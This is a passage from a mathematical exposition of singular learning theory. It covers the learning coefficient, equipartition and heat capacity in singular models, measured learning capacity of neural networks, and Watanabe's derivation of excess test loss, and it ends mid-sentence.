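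*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* shows that part of this sum approximates the Bayesian evidence. The proof constructs a machine that uses some of its random bits to choose a cell of parameter space, with probability proportional to the cell's prior mass, and others to draw an output from the model at the cell's centre. As it produces more outputs, it divides the cell into smaller ones. In a worked example with two parameters, it uses the whole unit square for the first output, a quadrant for the second and a square of side $\tfrac18$ for the third. The cells shrink fast enough that rounding the parameter to the cell's centre changes the log-probability of output $t$ by at most $1/t^2$. These errors total less than $\pi^2/6$, so the probability that the machine produces a given dataset is within a factor of 5.2 of the evidence $Z_n$, at every $n$.

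A fraction $\mathrm{Vol}(1/n)$ of the random tapes leads to parameters good enough for $n$ data points, so finding one takes about $\lambda\log_2n$ bits when $m=1$. This machine is one of those that contribute to $M$, so $-\log M(X_1\cdots X_n)$ is at most $F_n$ plus a constant, and Watanabe's formula for $F_n$ gives an upper bound on it. No lower bound follows, and the upper bound is often far from tight. If the true distribution is computable and belongs to the model, a program with that distribution built in uses a fixed number of bits to specify it, however large $n$ is, instead of the $\lambda\log n$ needed to find a good parameter by chance.

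The machine's design comes from a code that Einar Urdshals and colleagues built in 2025. Their code first transmits a description of a distribution from the model, then the data encoded with that distribution. When the model contains the true distribution, the code's excess length over the ideal code is $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term. In 2026 Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago arranged the cells as a tree and pruned every branch that contained no parameter with loss below $t$. The prior mass of the remaining branches is $\mathrm{Vol}(t)$, and $\lambda$ is the limit of $\log\mathrm{Vol}(t)/\log t$ as $t\to 0$. For the cross, this ratio is 0.31 at $t=10^{-4}$ and only 0.40 at $t=10^{-12}$, well short of its limit of ½, so it estimates $\lambda$ poorly when $m>1$.

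All these constructions count parameter values within a given model, and most of those values can implement a complicated function. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with $f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $w$ is between 0 and 1, $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is ½ if $f_1$ is the truth and $\tfrac1{16}$ if $f_2$ is. With the loss scaled so that the two functions are one unit apart, 56% of the interval fits the lookup table at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, and 0.13% fits the identity.

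They call the example contrived, since the parameters of a real network seem to work more like source code than like a dial between two functions. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies a model whose parameters are programs. A Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, has a table of instructions for what to write, which state to enter and which way to move, given the current symbol and state. In the model, each instruction becomes a probability distribution, as if a universal machine sometimes misread the table while running it. Ordinary programs are then particular points in a continuous space, and each correct program has its own local learning coefficient.

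Two programs with identical outputs can have different learning coefficients $\lambda$. As the sample size $n$ increases, the posterior mass near the program with the smaller $\lambda$ grows relative to the mass near the other by a power of $n$. The coefficients differ because misreadings affect the two programs' outputs differently. Program length cannot explain the difference, because every program in this space has the same number of states and symbols. To second order, the loss depends on how many single misreadings of each table entry make the output wrong for each input. If these counts are linearly dependent across entries, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss has a zero eigenvalue.

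In the extreme case of error correction, a program still gives the right answer after any single misreading, so the probability of a wrong answer is second order in the error rates. The loss is comparable to the square of that probability, so it is fourth order, and $\lambda$ is at most $d/4$ instead of $d/2$. The program may need extra code to do this, and a programmer might call it more complicated than one that doesn't correct errors. The coefficient also depends on the choice of universal machine, how the noise enters and the number of steps the program may run. Murfet and Troiani expect that lower-order terms of the free energy may also matter for programs, and they treat $\lambda$ as a starting point for the theory.

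## Equipartition and the effective number of degrees of freedom

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also determines the average excess loss under the posterior. Physicists know the regular case as the equipartition theorem. In thermal equilibrium at temperature $T$, if a coordinate adds its own squared term to the energy, that term averages $T/2$, whatever its coefficient. The oscillator in the earlier example has two such terms, so its average energy is $T$.

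Near the optimum of a regular model, $nK(w)$ is a sum of $d$ squared terms in suitable coordinates. By equipartition, its average under the tempered posterior is $d/(2\beta)$, and the model's heat capacity is $d/2$.

### Energy in a singular model

Keep the energy free of noise, so that $E=nK(w)$, and suppose that $m=1$. By the volume law, the prior mass of parameters with energy below $E$ is proportional to $E^\lambda$, so its density is proportional to $E^{\lambda-1}$. The tempered posterior multiplies this density by $e^{-\beta E}$, which gives

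$$p(E)\propto E^{\lambda-1}e^{-\beta E},\qquad \mathbb E_\beta[E]=\frac\lambda\beta,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_\beta(E)=\frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}.$$

This is a gamma distribution with shape $\lambda$. The heat capacity, $\beta^2$ times the variance, is $\lambda$. These formulas require $\beta n$ to be large, so that nearly all of the posterior mass lies where the loss is small enough for the volume law to be accurate.

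For a regular model, $2\beta E$ follows the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squared standard normal variables. For a singular model, the chi-squared distribution has $2\lambda$ degrees of freedom instead, so $2\lambda$ is the effective number of degrees of freedom. It need not be a whole number. The ten-layer linear network of the previous section has 100,000 parameters and $\lambda=2{,}750$, so its average energy is that of 5,500 quadratic directions.

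The contribution of a single parameter follows from a more general form of the theorem. *Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) states this form for any energy function, under some conditions on the equilibrium. In the notation used here, the average of $w_i\,\partial E/\partial w_j$ is $T$ if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. If $E=nw^{2k}$, then $w\,\partial E/\partial w=2kE$, so the average energy is $T/(2k)$. The parameter of $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$ contributes $\tfrac16$ at $\beta=1$, a third of what a regular parameter contributes.

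The parameters' contributions to the average energy add if the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters. For the mixture of two binomials, the leading terms $\theta_1^2+8\theta_2^4$ give $\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34$ in units of $T$. The contributions do not add for $a^2b^2$, because both parameters share one energy term. Applying the general formula to either $a$ or $b$ gives the same equation, $2\,\mathbb E[E]=T$. The average energy is therefore $T/2$, rather than the $T$ obtained by adding a contribution of $T/2$ for each parameter.

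*On the spatial distribution of thermal energy in equilibrium* (2015) stresses that the simple equipartition theorem covers only uncoupled degrees of freedom. Physicists can always rewrite a quadratic energy as a sum of uncoupled terms, but the quadratic part of $a^2b^2$ is zero at the crossing point $a=b=0$, so this method cannot uncouple $a$ and $b$ there.

### The correction when the multiplicity exceeds one

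The figure of $T/2$ for the cross is only a limit. The general formula comes from integration by parts, which leaves a term from the edge of the parameter region. For a bowl this term is negligible because the posterior density at the edge is almost zero. The arms of the cross reach the edge, however. On the square $[-1,1]^2$ with a uniform prior and $\beta=1$, the exact relation is

$$\mathbb E[E]=\tfrac12(1-B),$$

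where $B$ is the posterior density of $a$ at $a=1$ plus its density at $a=-1$. At $n=1000$, $B$ is 0.23 and the average energy is 0.39. Enlarging the square to the whole plane doesn't remove the problem, since the partition function would then be infinite.

For general $m$, start from the noise-free free energy, $-\log Z=\lambda\log(\beta n)-(m-1)\log\log(\beta n)$ plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives

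$$\mathbb E_\beta[E]\approx\frac\lambda\beta-\frac{m-1}{\beta\log(\beta n)}.$$

Ohzeki (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics*, states the same leading term with a remainder of order $1/(\beta\log\beta n)$. Differentiating again and multiplying by $-\beta^2$ gives the heat capacity. At $\beta=1$ it is

$$C\approx\lambda-(m-1)\frac{\log n+1}{(\log n)^2}.$$

The learning capacity of LaMont and Wiggins is $-n^2$ times the second derivative of the average free energy with respect to $n$. Without noise, it equals the heat capacity because $Z$ depends only on $\beta n$. With noisy data, averaging Watanabe's formula gives the same expression for the learning capacity if the derivatives of the remainder are negligible. The heat capacity at $\beta=1$, however, generally has a different limit.

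For $\lambda=\tfrac12$, $m=2$ and $n=1000$, the correction is 0.17, so the capacity is about 0.33 instead of 0.5. The constant inside the logarithm still matters at this size. An exact calculation for the noise-free cross gives 0.37 at a thousand data points and 0.43 at a million, and coming within 0.01 of the limit would take about $10^{43}$ data points. LaMont and Wiggins's results table gives an error of order $1/n$ for singular models, which is too small when $m>1$.

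### Cases where the count departs from half the number of parameters

LaMont and Wiggins introduced the learning capacity to measure how quickly prediction improves with more data. In a regular model, the expected test loss exceeds its minimum by $1/(2n)$ per parameter, which they identify with equipartition at temperature $1/n$. For a singular model, they write the capacity as $\gamma/2$. Since their $\gamma$ is $2\lambda$, the capacity is $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ is the effective number of degrees of freedom.

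**An informative prior.** Their first case is a normal model with $d$ unknown means, known variance $\sigma^2$, and a normal prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ from which the true means also come. Let $N_0=\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$, the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. The average normalised free energy is $\tfrac d2\log(1+n/N_0)$, and differentiating it twice gives

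$$C=\frac{d}{2(1+N_0/n)^2}.$$

The capacity is 25% of $d/2$ at $n=N_0$ and 83% at $n=10N_0$. When $n$ is much smaller than $N_0$, the prior already determines the means well, so new data hardly improve the predictions.

*Learning Capacity* extends the calculation to a quadratic loss that is steeper in some directions than in others. If the second derivatives of the loss along its principal directions are $h_1,\dots,h_d$, and the prior is a normal distribution centred at the optimum with variance $1/\epsilon$ in every direction, then

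$$C=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{nh_i}{nh_i+\epsilon}\right)^2 .$$

Each direction starts to contribute to the capacity when $nh_i$ exceeds $\epsilon$. For ten directions with $h_i=1,10^{-1},\dots,10^{-9}$ and $\epsilon=1$, the capacity is 1.5 at a thousand data points and 3.0 at a million, out of a possible 5. With a flat prior, it would be 5 at every sample size, however unequal the $h_i$ are.

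The paper then simplifies the sum by assuming that every $nh_i$ is much larger than $\epsilon$. The simplified formula is unreliable for neural networks because it fails in the flat directions that make their capacity small. Even the exact sum does not account for singular directions. For example, at the origin, where the zero lines of $a^2b^2$ cross, every second derivative is zero, so the sum is zero, but $\lambda$ is $\tfrac12$.

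**A mixture of exponentials.** LaMont and Wiggins next consider the lifetimes of a population made up of two chemical species that decay at different rates. The density is $p_1k_1e^{-k_1t}+p_2k_2e^{-k_2t}$ with $p_1+p_2=1$, so there are three free parameters, with a flat prior. They computed the capacity numerically at $n=100$ for two true distributions:

- With equal shares and rates of 1 and 10, the capacity is 1.5, the regular value for three parameters.
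- With only the first species present, the capacity is 0.61.

In the second case the rate of the absent species has no effect, and LaMont and Wiggins describe the model as having effectively one parameter, $k_1$. One regular parameter would give 0.5. The limit for large $n$ is probably $\lambda=\tfrac34$, by the same expansion that gives $\tfrac34$ for the mixture of two normals. The computed 0.61 is between the two, and a hundred observations may simply be too few. The result may also depend on an upper limit for the rates, because a flat prior on unlimited rates makes the evidence infinite. (As $k_2$ grows, the likelihood approaches a positive constant instead of zero.)

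**Integer means.** The third case is a normal model whose unknown mean must be a whole number. With few data the standard error $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is much larger than 1, so the restriction to integers makes no difference and the capacity is $\tfrac12$ per mean. With many data only one integer remains plausible, and the capacity falls to zero. LaMont and Wiggins compare this with the freezing-out of quantum degrees of freedom, which stop contributing to the heat capacity when the temperature is too low to lift the system from its lowest state to the first excited level.

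The capacity rises above $\tfrac12$ before it falls. The excess test loss at $n$ is the integral of $C(k)/k^2$ over $k$ greater than $n$, and at small $n$ it is almost exactly $1/(2n)$, as for a continuous mean. A capacity that only fell from $\tfrac12$ to zero would make this integral too small. For $\sigma^2=15$, the variance in their plot, expanding the free energy gives a peak of about 0.68 near $n=185$ and a value of 0.14 by $n=590$. The transition therefore occurs when the standard error is roughly a fifth of the spacing between integers.

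The capacity can also exceed half the number of parameters even as the sample size $n$ grows. Suppose the data are uniform on $[0,L]$ with $L$ unknown. The divergence $\log(L/L_0)$ grows linearly as $L$ rises above the true value $L_0$, and is infinite below it. A linear energy has average $T$, by the same argument that gives $T/(2k)$ for $w^{2k}$, so the capacity is 1 for one parameter. In the exponential model with an unknown rate, their formula gives an excess that disappears as $n$ grows, with a capacity of 0.76 at $n=1$ and 0.53 at $n=10$.

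### Three causes of a low capacity

LaMont and Wiggins call a model predictively sloppy if its capacity is below $d/2$. This definition is better than one based on the spread of the Fisher information's eigenvalues, because that spread changes with the coordinates. But it groups together models that behave differently as data accumulate.

| Cause | Capacity with few data | Capacity with many data | Physical counterpart |
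|---|---|---|---|
| Prior outweighs the data | Near 0 | $d/2$ | Position of a gas particle in a box |
| Parameters take discrete values | $d/2$, if the prior is broad | 0 | Quantum energy levels |
| Truth is singular for the model | Depends on the prior | $\lambda$ | Potential that is not quadratic |

A gas particle's position adds nothing to its heat capacity because the particle's energy is the same everywhere in the box and only the walls limit its position. LaMont and Wiggins call this high-temperature freeze-out and classify the exponential mixture the same way. The comparison is misleading when the truth is exactly singular, because adding data, which corresponds to lowering the temperature, never restores the missing degrees of freedom.

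A true parameter that is close to a singularity, but not at it, behaves like the high-temperature case. Suppose that the true parameter of $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$ is $t=0.3$, so the true mean is 0.027. Distinguishing this mean from zero takes well over $1/0.027^2\approx1{,}400$ observations. With a few hundred observations, the capacity is close to $\tfrac16$, and with many thousands it approaches $\tfrac12$. A measured capacity that rises with the sample size $n$ therefore doesn't show whether the prior or a nearby singularity caused the rise.

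### Measuring the capacity of trained networks

LaMont and Wiggins speculated that a low learning capacity might explain why models with very many parameters predict well. Daiwei Chen, Wei-Kai Chang and Pratik Chaudhari tested this idea on neural networks in *Learning Capacity* (revised 2024). They measured the test loss at about 15 sample sizes, up to 50,000 for images, and estimated the capacity from the slope of the curve.

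At each size they drew four datasets and divided each into five parts. They trained networks on four parts and tested them on the fifth, rotating the parts and using five random initialisations each time. This makes 100 networks per sample size. Differentiating the measured losses directly would amplify their errors, so they assumed that the capacity follows a sigmoid,

$$C(n)=\frac{a}{1+e^{\,b-c\log n}},$$

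integrated it to get a predicted loss curve, and fitted $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the measurements. A polynomial fit gave similar estimates.

The table shows the results at the largest sample size for three tasks: telling even handwritten digits from odd ones (MNIST), classifying photographs (CIFAR-10) and predicting text (WikiText-2).

| Network | Task | Weights | Capacity | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
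| Fully connected, 100 hidden units | MNIST | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.09 |
| LeNet | MNIST | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.04 |
| AllCNN | CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 0.53 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 0.43 |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13,480,817 | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 5.53 |
| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 13,962,014 | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 4.86 |

All the capacities are below 2% of the number of weights, or 4% of the regular value $d/2$. The uncertainties for MNIST are almost as large as the estimates, so we cannot tell from these figures whether LeNet's capacity differs from that of the fully connected network.

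The capacity also depends on the task. In a synthetic experiment, a fixed random network labelled 200-dimensional inputs, and the fully connected network learned from the labels. The capacity was 1,117 when the variance of the inputs was spread over many directions and 70 when nearly all of it was in one direction. This agrees with the theory, in which $\lambda$ depends on the true distribution as well as the model.

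The evidence that capacity predicts test loss is weaker. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari ranked models at the same sample size by capacity and by test loss, and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the fraction of pairs that two rankings order alike minus the fraction that they order oppositely. It averaged 0.40 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10, so if there were no ties, the rankings agreed on 70% and 61% of pairs. On WikiText-2 it was $-0.03$. At the largest sample size, the network with the higher capacity has the *lower* loss on both CIFAR-10 and WikiText-2. The prediction may have failed on text because they took the first $n$ rows of the corpus instead of a random sample, and neighbouring passages are not independent.

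Within a single architecture, $\tau$ was below $-0.79$, so larger capacities went with smaller losses. This correlation is not very informative, because the fitted capacity rises with $n$ by construction while the loss falls. For most fixed sample sizes, test loss rose steadily with capacity, but the relation was not statistically significant at 50,000 samples. The loss can instead show double descent when plotted against the number of weights, falling, rising and then falling again.

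The sigmoid fit needs some caution because a sigmoid always levels off, so it can't represent a capacity that keeps rising, as in the example with ten unequal directions. If LeNet's capacity stayed at 231, unlimited further data would lower its loss by only $231/50{,}000\approx0.005$, from 0.04 to about 0.035. That seems a high minimum loss for telling even digits from odd ones, and the plateau may come partly from the choice of curve. A sigmoid also resembles the capacity of a normal model with an informative prior, so a good fit is not evidence of singularity. The paper calls the upper plateau "freezing", but physicists use that word for a loss of heat capacity, and equipartition predicts a constant capacity.

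### Why these numbers are not learning coefficients

*Learning Capacity* claims that its procedure is an effective way to calculate $\lambda$. The claim relies on the fact that $F_n-F_{n-1}$ is the log loss on the new data point when the learner averages the predicted probability over the posterior before taking the log. The experiments instead average the log losses of individual networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. These networks are not draws from the posterior, and the procedure does not compute $Z_n$.

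Computing the loss before averaging over the posterior, rather than after, can double the expected excess loss. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the posterior-averaged forecast has an expected excess loss of about $1/(2n)$, while a single parameter drawn from the posterior has $1/n$. A capacity estimated from single draws would therefore be 1 instead of $\tfrac12$.

Optimisation can cause a larger error in the measured capacity of a singular model. Suppose we fit $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$ by minimising the training loss when the truth is $t=0$. The fitted mean $t^3$ is the sample mean, whose expected excess loss is $1/(2n)$, so the measured capacity is $\tfrac12$. The learning coefficient under a uniform prior on $t$ is only $\tfrac16$. The singularity does not affect the measured capacity because the optimiser does not use the prior, which puts a large mass on means near zero.

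The paper also describes drawing each dataset with replacement before dividing it into parts. Taken literally, this means copies of one image could fall in both the training and the test parts. With 50,000 draws from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, about 55% of the test images would also be in the training data. With 200 draws, almost none would be, so the overlap would distort the slope of the loss curve as well as its height.

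Chen, Chang and Chaudhari also sampled the weights using gradient steps plus random noise, which is closer to the definition. The estimated capacities were much higher than those from ordinary training. This method also replaces the log loss $-\log p$ with $1-p$, an approximation that is accurate only when the predicted probability $p$ is close to one. By contrast, two standard optimisers gave capacities similar to each other for wide residual networks. The estimates may therefore be fairly stable across common training methods but still far from the Bayesian value.

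The procedure needs only a learning curve, so it also works for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no parameter posterior. It is best understood as a measure of how fast a particular training method improves with data.

More recently, Plummer kept a posterior but varied $\beta$ instead of $n$, in a normal mixture, a reduced-rank regression and a small neural network. He tracked quantities that don't depend on how the parameters are labelled, such as $|\mu|$ in a mixture with means $\pm\mu$, and found sharp peaks in their fluctuations at particular temperatures. These peaks show where the posterior reorganises, not whether the average energy is $\lambda/\beta$.

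Training rarely reaches equilibrium, so Ohzeki proposes a coefficient $\lambda_R$ that depends on the algorithm, its settings and the time allowed, and suggests adapting the local estimator of $\lambda$ to measure it. He assumes that the distribution of trained weights has the form $e^{-nL_R(w)}$ times a smooth factor, for some analytic effective loss $L_R$. He acknowledges that this is not a theorem for arbitrary training dynamics, and he reports no experiments.

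## Test loss as the free energy added by one more data point

The learning capacity is a second difference of the free energy with respect to sample size. The first difference is the Bayesian learner's log loss on the next data point.

Write $p_n(x)$ for the predictive distribution after $n$ data points. Averaging the new point's likelihood over the posterior gives

$$p_n(X_{n+1})=\frac1{Z_n}\int\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n+1}p(X_i|w)\,dw=\frac{Z_{n+1}}{Z_n},$$

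and therefore

$$-\log p_n(X_{n+1})=F_{n+1}-F_n .$$

This identity is exact for every model, prior and dataset. With no data, $Z_0=1$ and $F_0=0$, so adding up the losses from the first point to the last gives

$$F_n=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}-\log p_k(X_{k+1}).$$

The sum is the chain rule of probability in logarithmic form. By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the product of each item's conditional probability given the earlier ones.

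Suppose the ten coin tosses came out as HHTHHTHHTH. Under a uniform prior, the predictive probability of heads after $h$ heads in $k$ tosses is $(h+1)/(k+2)$. The ten forecasts give the actual outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5, 4/6, 2/7, 5/8, 6/9, 3/10 and 7/11. Their product is the evidence, 1/1320, so the free energy is $\log 1320=7.19$. If all seven heads had come first, the heads would have contributed $\log8=2.08$ and the tails $\log165=5.11$, for the same total.

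The running total also shows where the unknown-bias model loses more than the fair-coin model, which loses 0.69 on every toss. In the first order, the unknown-bias model's total loss is 0.41 higher after three tosses. It loses less over the last seven, 4.70 against 4.85, but its total is still higher at the end.

The same sum is the length of a message. An ideal code uses $-\log_2p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$. If the sender and the receiver start from the same prior and update after every toss, they make the same forecasts, so the sender doesn't need to transmit any parameters. The message takes $F_n/\log2$ bits, which is 10.4 for the ten tosses, compared with 10 for a code that assumes a fair coin. This scheme is called prequential coding, from the statistician Philip Dawid's blend of "predictive" and "sequential".

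### Why subtraction does not prove the λ/n law

Now average over datasets and over the next point, and subtract the loss of the true distribution. Let $\bar F_n$ be the expected normalised free energy and $g_n$ the expected divergence from $q$ to $p_n$, which is the expected excess test loss. Then

$$g_n=\bar F_{n+1}-\bar F_n .$$

A divergence is never negative, so $\bar F_n$ never falls as data accumulate, although the normalised free energy of a single dataset can.

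The leading term of Watanabe's formula, $\lambda\log n$, grows by about $\lambda/n$ per data point, which suggests that $g_n\approx\lambda/n$. LaMont and Wiggins differentiate the free-energy formula in this way to get their average energy for singular models. Their answer is right, but this step doesn't prove it, because the formula leaves a bounded remainder that could change by more than $\lambda/n$ from one sample size to the next.

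For example, the sequence

$$\bar F_n=\tfrac12\log n+0.3\sin(\log n)$$

fits the formula with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$. Its increments are positive and fall steadily, as a respectable learning curve should. But $n$ times the increment is about $0.5+0.3\cos(\log n)$, which swings between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* gives a sharper formula, with a constant in place of the bounded remainder. This still doesn't determine the increments, because a term that tends to zero can have increments comparable to $\lambda/n$. For example, $0.2\sin\!\big((\log n)^2\big)/\log n$ tends to zero, but its increments are about $0.4\cos\!\big((\log n)^2\big)/n$, which can be nearly as large as $\lambda/n$.

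A remainder that converges to a constant would be enough if $g_n$ were nonincreasing in $n$ from some point on. That would need its own proof, and $g_n$ can rise at small $n$ even for the Gaussian mean. With a standard normal prior and the truth at zero, the expected excess test loss is 0.097 before any data and 0.119 after one observation. It rises because the prior's forecast is already centred correctly and a single noisy observation shifts it away.

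Conversely, if $ng_n$ tends to $\lambda$, then summing the losses gives a free energy with leading term $\lambda\log n$.

### Watanabe's direct proof

Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, works on the predictive distribution itself and never subtracts one free energy from another. He first shows that parameters with $K(w)$ above any fixed tolerance stop mattering to $ng_n$ as $n$ grows. Near the optimal set, he uses the coordinates from resolution of singularities. In these coordinates $K$ is a product of even powers, written $u^{2k}$ for short, and the log density ratio also factorises:

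$$\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}=u^k\,a(x,u).$$

On the optimal set, the mean square of $a(X,u)$ is exactly 2. Let $t=nu^{2k}$, the noise-free energy. The total energy relative to the truth is then $t-\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)$. As $n$ grows, the random function $\xi_n$ approaches a Gaussian process $\xi$, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. In the limit, the posterior weight of $t$ at each point of the optimal set is proportional to

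$$t^{\lambda-1}e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi}.$$

Without the noise term this would be the gamma distribution of the previous section.

Write $\langle\cdot\rangle$ for the average over this limiting posterior, $\mathbb E$ for the average over the noise, and $g^*$ for the limit of $ng_n$. Expanding the predictive log loss to second order gives

$$g^*=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\mathbb E_X\!\left[\langle a\sqrt t\rangle^2\right].$$

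Two integrations by parts evaluate it. The first is over $t$ and holds for any fixed noise:

$$\lambda=\langle t\rangle-\tfrac12\langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle .$$

The second is over the noise. For a standard normal variable $z$, the mean of $zf(z)$ equals the mean of $f'(z)$. Applying this rule to $\xi$, and using the mean square of 2, gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle=\mathbb E\langle t\rangle-g^* .$$

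Averaging the first equation over the noise and substituting the second gives $g^*=\lambda$. For the Gaussian mean, both $\mathbb E\langle t\rangle$ and $\mathbb E\langle\sqrt t\,\xi\rangle$ are 1, so the result is ½, as expected.

A random quantity can converge in distribution while rare datasets that give it extreme values keep its mean from converging to the mean of the limit. Watanabe rules this out by bounding the third moment of the largest squared fluctuation of the noise, assuming that the log density ratio has finite sixth moments.

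The theorem therefore gives $g_n=\lambda/n+o(1/n)$, where the remainder is negligible compared with $1/n$. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, write the remainder as $O(1/n)$, which, read literally, would allow any coefficient of $1/n$. Kurumadani includes the next term, $-(m-1)/(n\log n)$. For the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$ with zero slope and 1,000 data points, this term lowers the excess loss from 0.00050 to about 0.00036.

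The proof assumes that the model contains the true distribution and that the prior, wherever it vanishes, does so like an analytic function. Watanabe gives $e^{-1/\|w\|^2}$ as a prior for which the law fails when the true parameter is at the origin, because the prior vanishes there faster than any power. For a Gaussian mean with this prior, the posterior concentrates near $|w|=(2/n)^{1/4}$ and the excess loss falls only as about $0.7/\sqrt n$. At 10,000 data points the excess loss is about 0.007, compared with 0.00005 under the regular law.

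Watanabe also checked the law by simulation on reduced-rank regression, with six inputs, six outputs, a true map of rank 3 and 500 data points. He sampled the posterior with the Metropolis method and averaged over 25 datasets.

| Hidden units | $\lambda/n$ | Measured excess test loss | $d/(2n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.060 |
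| 6 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.072 |

All four measurements are within one standard error (about 0.0015 to 0.0018) of $\lambda/n$, and the value predicted from the parameter count is clearly wrong. With one or two hidden units, the network cannot represent a map of rank 3, so the excess loss is about 6.2 and 3.0 respectively, and more data cannot bring it to zero.

### One step of the Gaussian mean

In the Gaussian mean example, with a standard normal prior and true mean zero, the expected normalised free energy is 0.701 at $n=9$ and 0.744 at $n=10$, so the tenth data point adds 0.043. Half the posterior variance at $n=9$, $1/(2(n+1))=0.05$, is a reasonable first estimate but slightly too high.

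The predictive distribution after nine points is normal with variance 1.1. If the squared error of the posterior mean averaged 0.1, equal to the posterior variance, the excess loss would be $\tfrac12\log1.1=0.048$. But the prior shrinks the posterior mean to $0.9\bar x$, towards the true mean of zero, so its squared error averages only 0.09 and the excess loss is 0.043. About two thirds of the gap between 0.05 and 0.043 comes from the prior being centred on the true mean, and the rest from the difference between $\tfrac12\log1.1$ and 0.05.

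If the true mean were 3, the same prior would shrink the estimate in the wrong direction and the tenth point would add 0.084. LaMont and Wiggins draw the true mean from the prior, which gives 0.048. The prior's effect on the increment falls as $1/n^2$, so by $n=99$ the increment when the true mean is zero is 0.0049, close to the simple guess of 0.005.

### Choosing a model by its history or by its next prediction

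Watanabe remarks that the model with the lowest free energy $F_n$ does not in general have the lowest test loss. The two rankings can differ because $F_n$ is the sum of every loss since the first data point, while the test loss reflects only the model's current performance.

Suppose the true mean is 0.2, and compare the Gaussian model with a rival that fixes the mean at zero. The rival's excess loss is $0.2^2/2=0.02$ on every point. The Gaussian model's expected excess loss is lower than this from $n=23$ onwards, but its poor early forecasts keep its expected free energy above the rival's until $n=89$. For sample sizes from 23 to 88, expected free energy therefore favours the rival even though the Gaussian model predicts the next point better on average. Free energy is the quantity to compare when asking which model made the data more probable, and the increment is the relevant one for forecasting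 the next observation.

### Two quantities called average energy

The average energy obtained from $\beta$ is the posterior's loss on its own training data. LaMont and Wiggins's version, obtained from $n$, is the leave-one-out loss:

$$U=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{Z(\text{all points})}{Z(\text{all points except }i)} .$$

Each term of $U$ is the increment identity applied to one data point as if it had arrived last, so the expected value of $U$ is exactly the expected test loss of a learner with $n-1$ data points.

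If we leave out one head from the coin data, six heads and three tails remain, and the predictive probability of heads is 7/11. If we leave out one tail, the predictive probability of tails is 3/11.

| Loss per toss | Unknown bias | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average on the training data | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.706 | 0.693 |

The unknown-bias model looks better on the tosses it learned from and worse on held-out tosses. Ten times the leave-one-out loss is 7.06, a little below the free energy of 7.19, because each leave-one-out forecast uses nine tosses, while the sum for $F_n$ includes forecasts made with hardly any data.

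Leave-one-out cross-validation needs only the full posterior, because the ratio $Z(\text{all except }i)/Z(\text{all})$ is the full posterior's average of $1/p(X_i|w)$. For a head, this average is 11/7, as expected. An estimate from sampled parameters can be noisy, because a few samples that give $X_i$ a tiny probability may dominate the average.

*Learning Capacity* describes its average energy first as the average loss of weights drawn from the posterior and then as the loss on a new data point. Only the second description fits the paper's definition of average energy, which uses a derivative with respect to $n$.

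### Where the identity fails

The identity requires $\beta=1$. At any other $\beta$, the ratio $Z_{n+1}(\beta)/Z_n(\beta)$ is the tempered posterior's average of $p(X_{n+1}|w)^\beta$, which is not a forecast. After the ten tosses with $\beta=\tfrac12$, this ratio is 0.79 for heads and 0.58 for tails, which add up to 1.37 instead of 1. The tempered posterior still makes a proper forecast, which gives heads a probability of 0.64, but the free energy is not the sum of that forecast's losses. In singular models, the forecast's limiting excess loss generally depends on the singular fluctuation as well as on $\lambda$.

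It also requires log loss, because only the logarithm turns the product of conditional probabilities into a sum. The total squared error or number of misclassifications does not equal minus the log of the evidence.

The chain rule holds even when the data are dependent, provided that the likelihood of each new point is conditioned on the earlier ones. Independence matters when we treat the next point's loss as the test loss. If the next point comes from a different distribution or depends on the earlier points, the increment still measures the loss on that point but is a poor guide to the loss on a fresh sample.

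The identity holds only for the posterior-averaged forecast, not for a single draw from the posterior or a single trained network. If we retrain a network after every data point and add up its losses on the next one, the sum is a valid code length for that training method, but it is not $F_n$. For example, a coin model fitted by maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of one after a single head, so the first tail takes infinitely many bits to encode.

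## Singular fluctuation, energy variance and heat capacity

At $\beta=1$, the learning coefficient determines the expected test loss of the posterior-averaged forecast. The training loss, and the test loss at other temperatures, also depend on a second constant, $\nu$, which Watanabe calls the singular fluctuation. Like heat capacity, $\nu$ comes from a variance under the posterior, but of a different quantity.

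### The functional variance

Take the log-likelihood of one data point, compute its variance under the tempered posterior, and add up the results over the dataset. This gives the functional variance,

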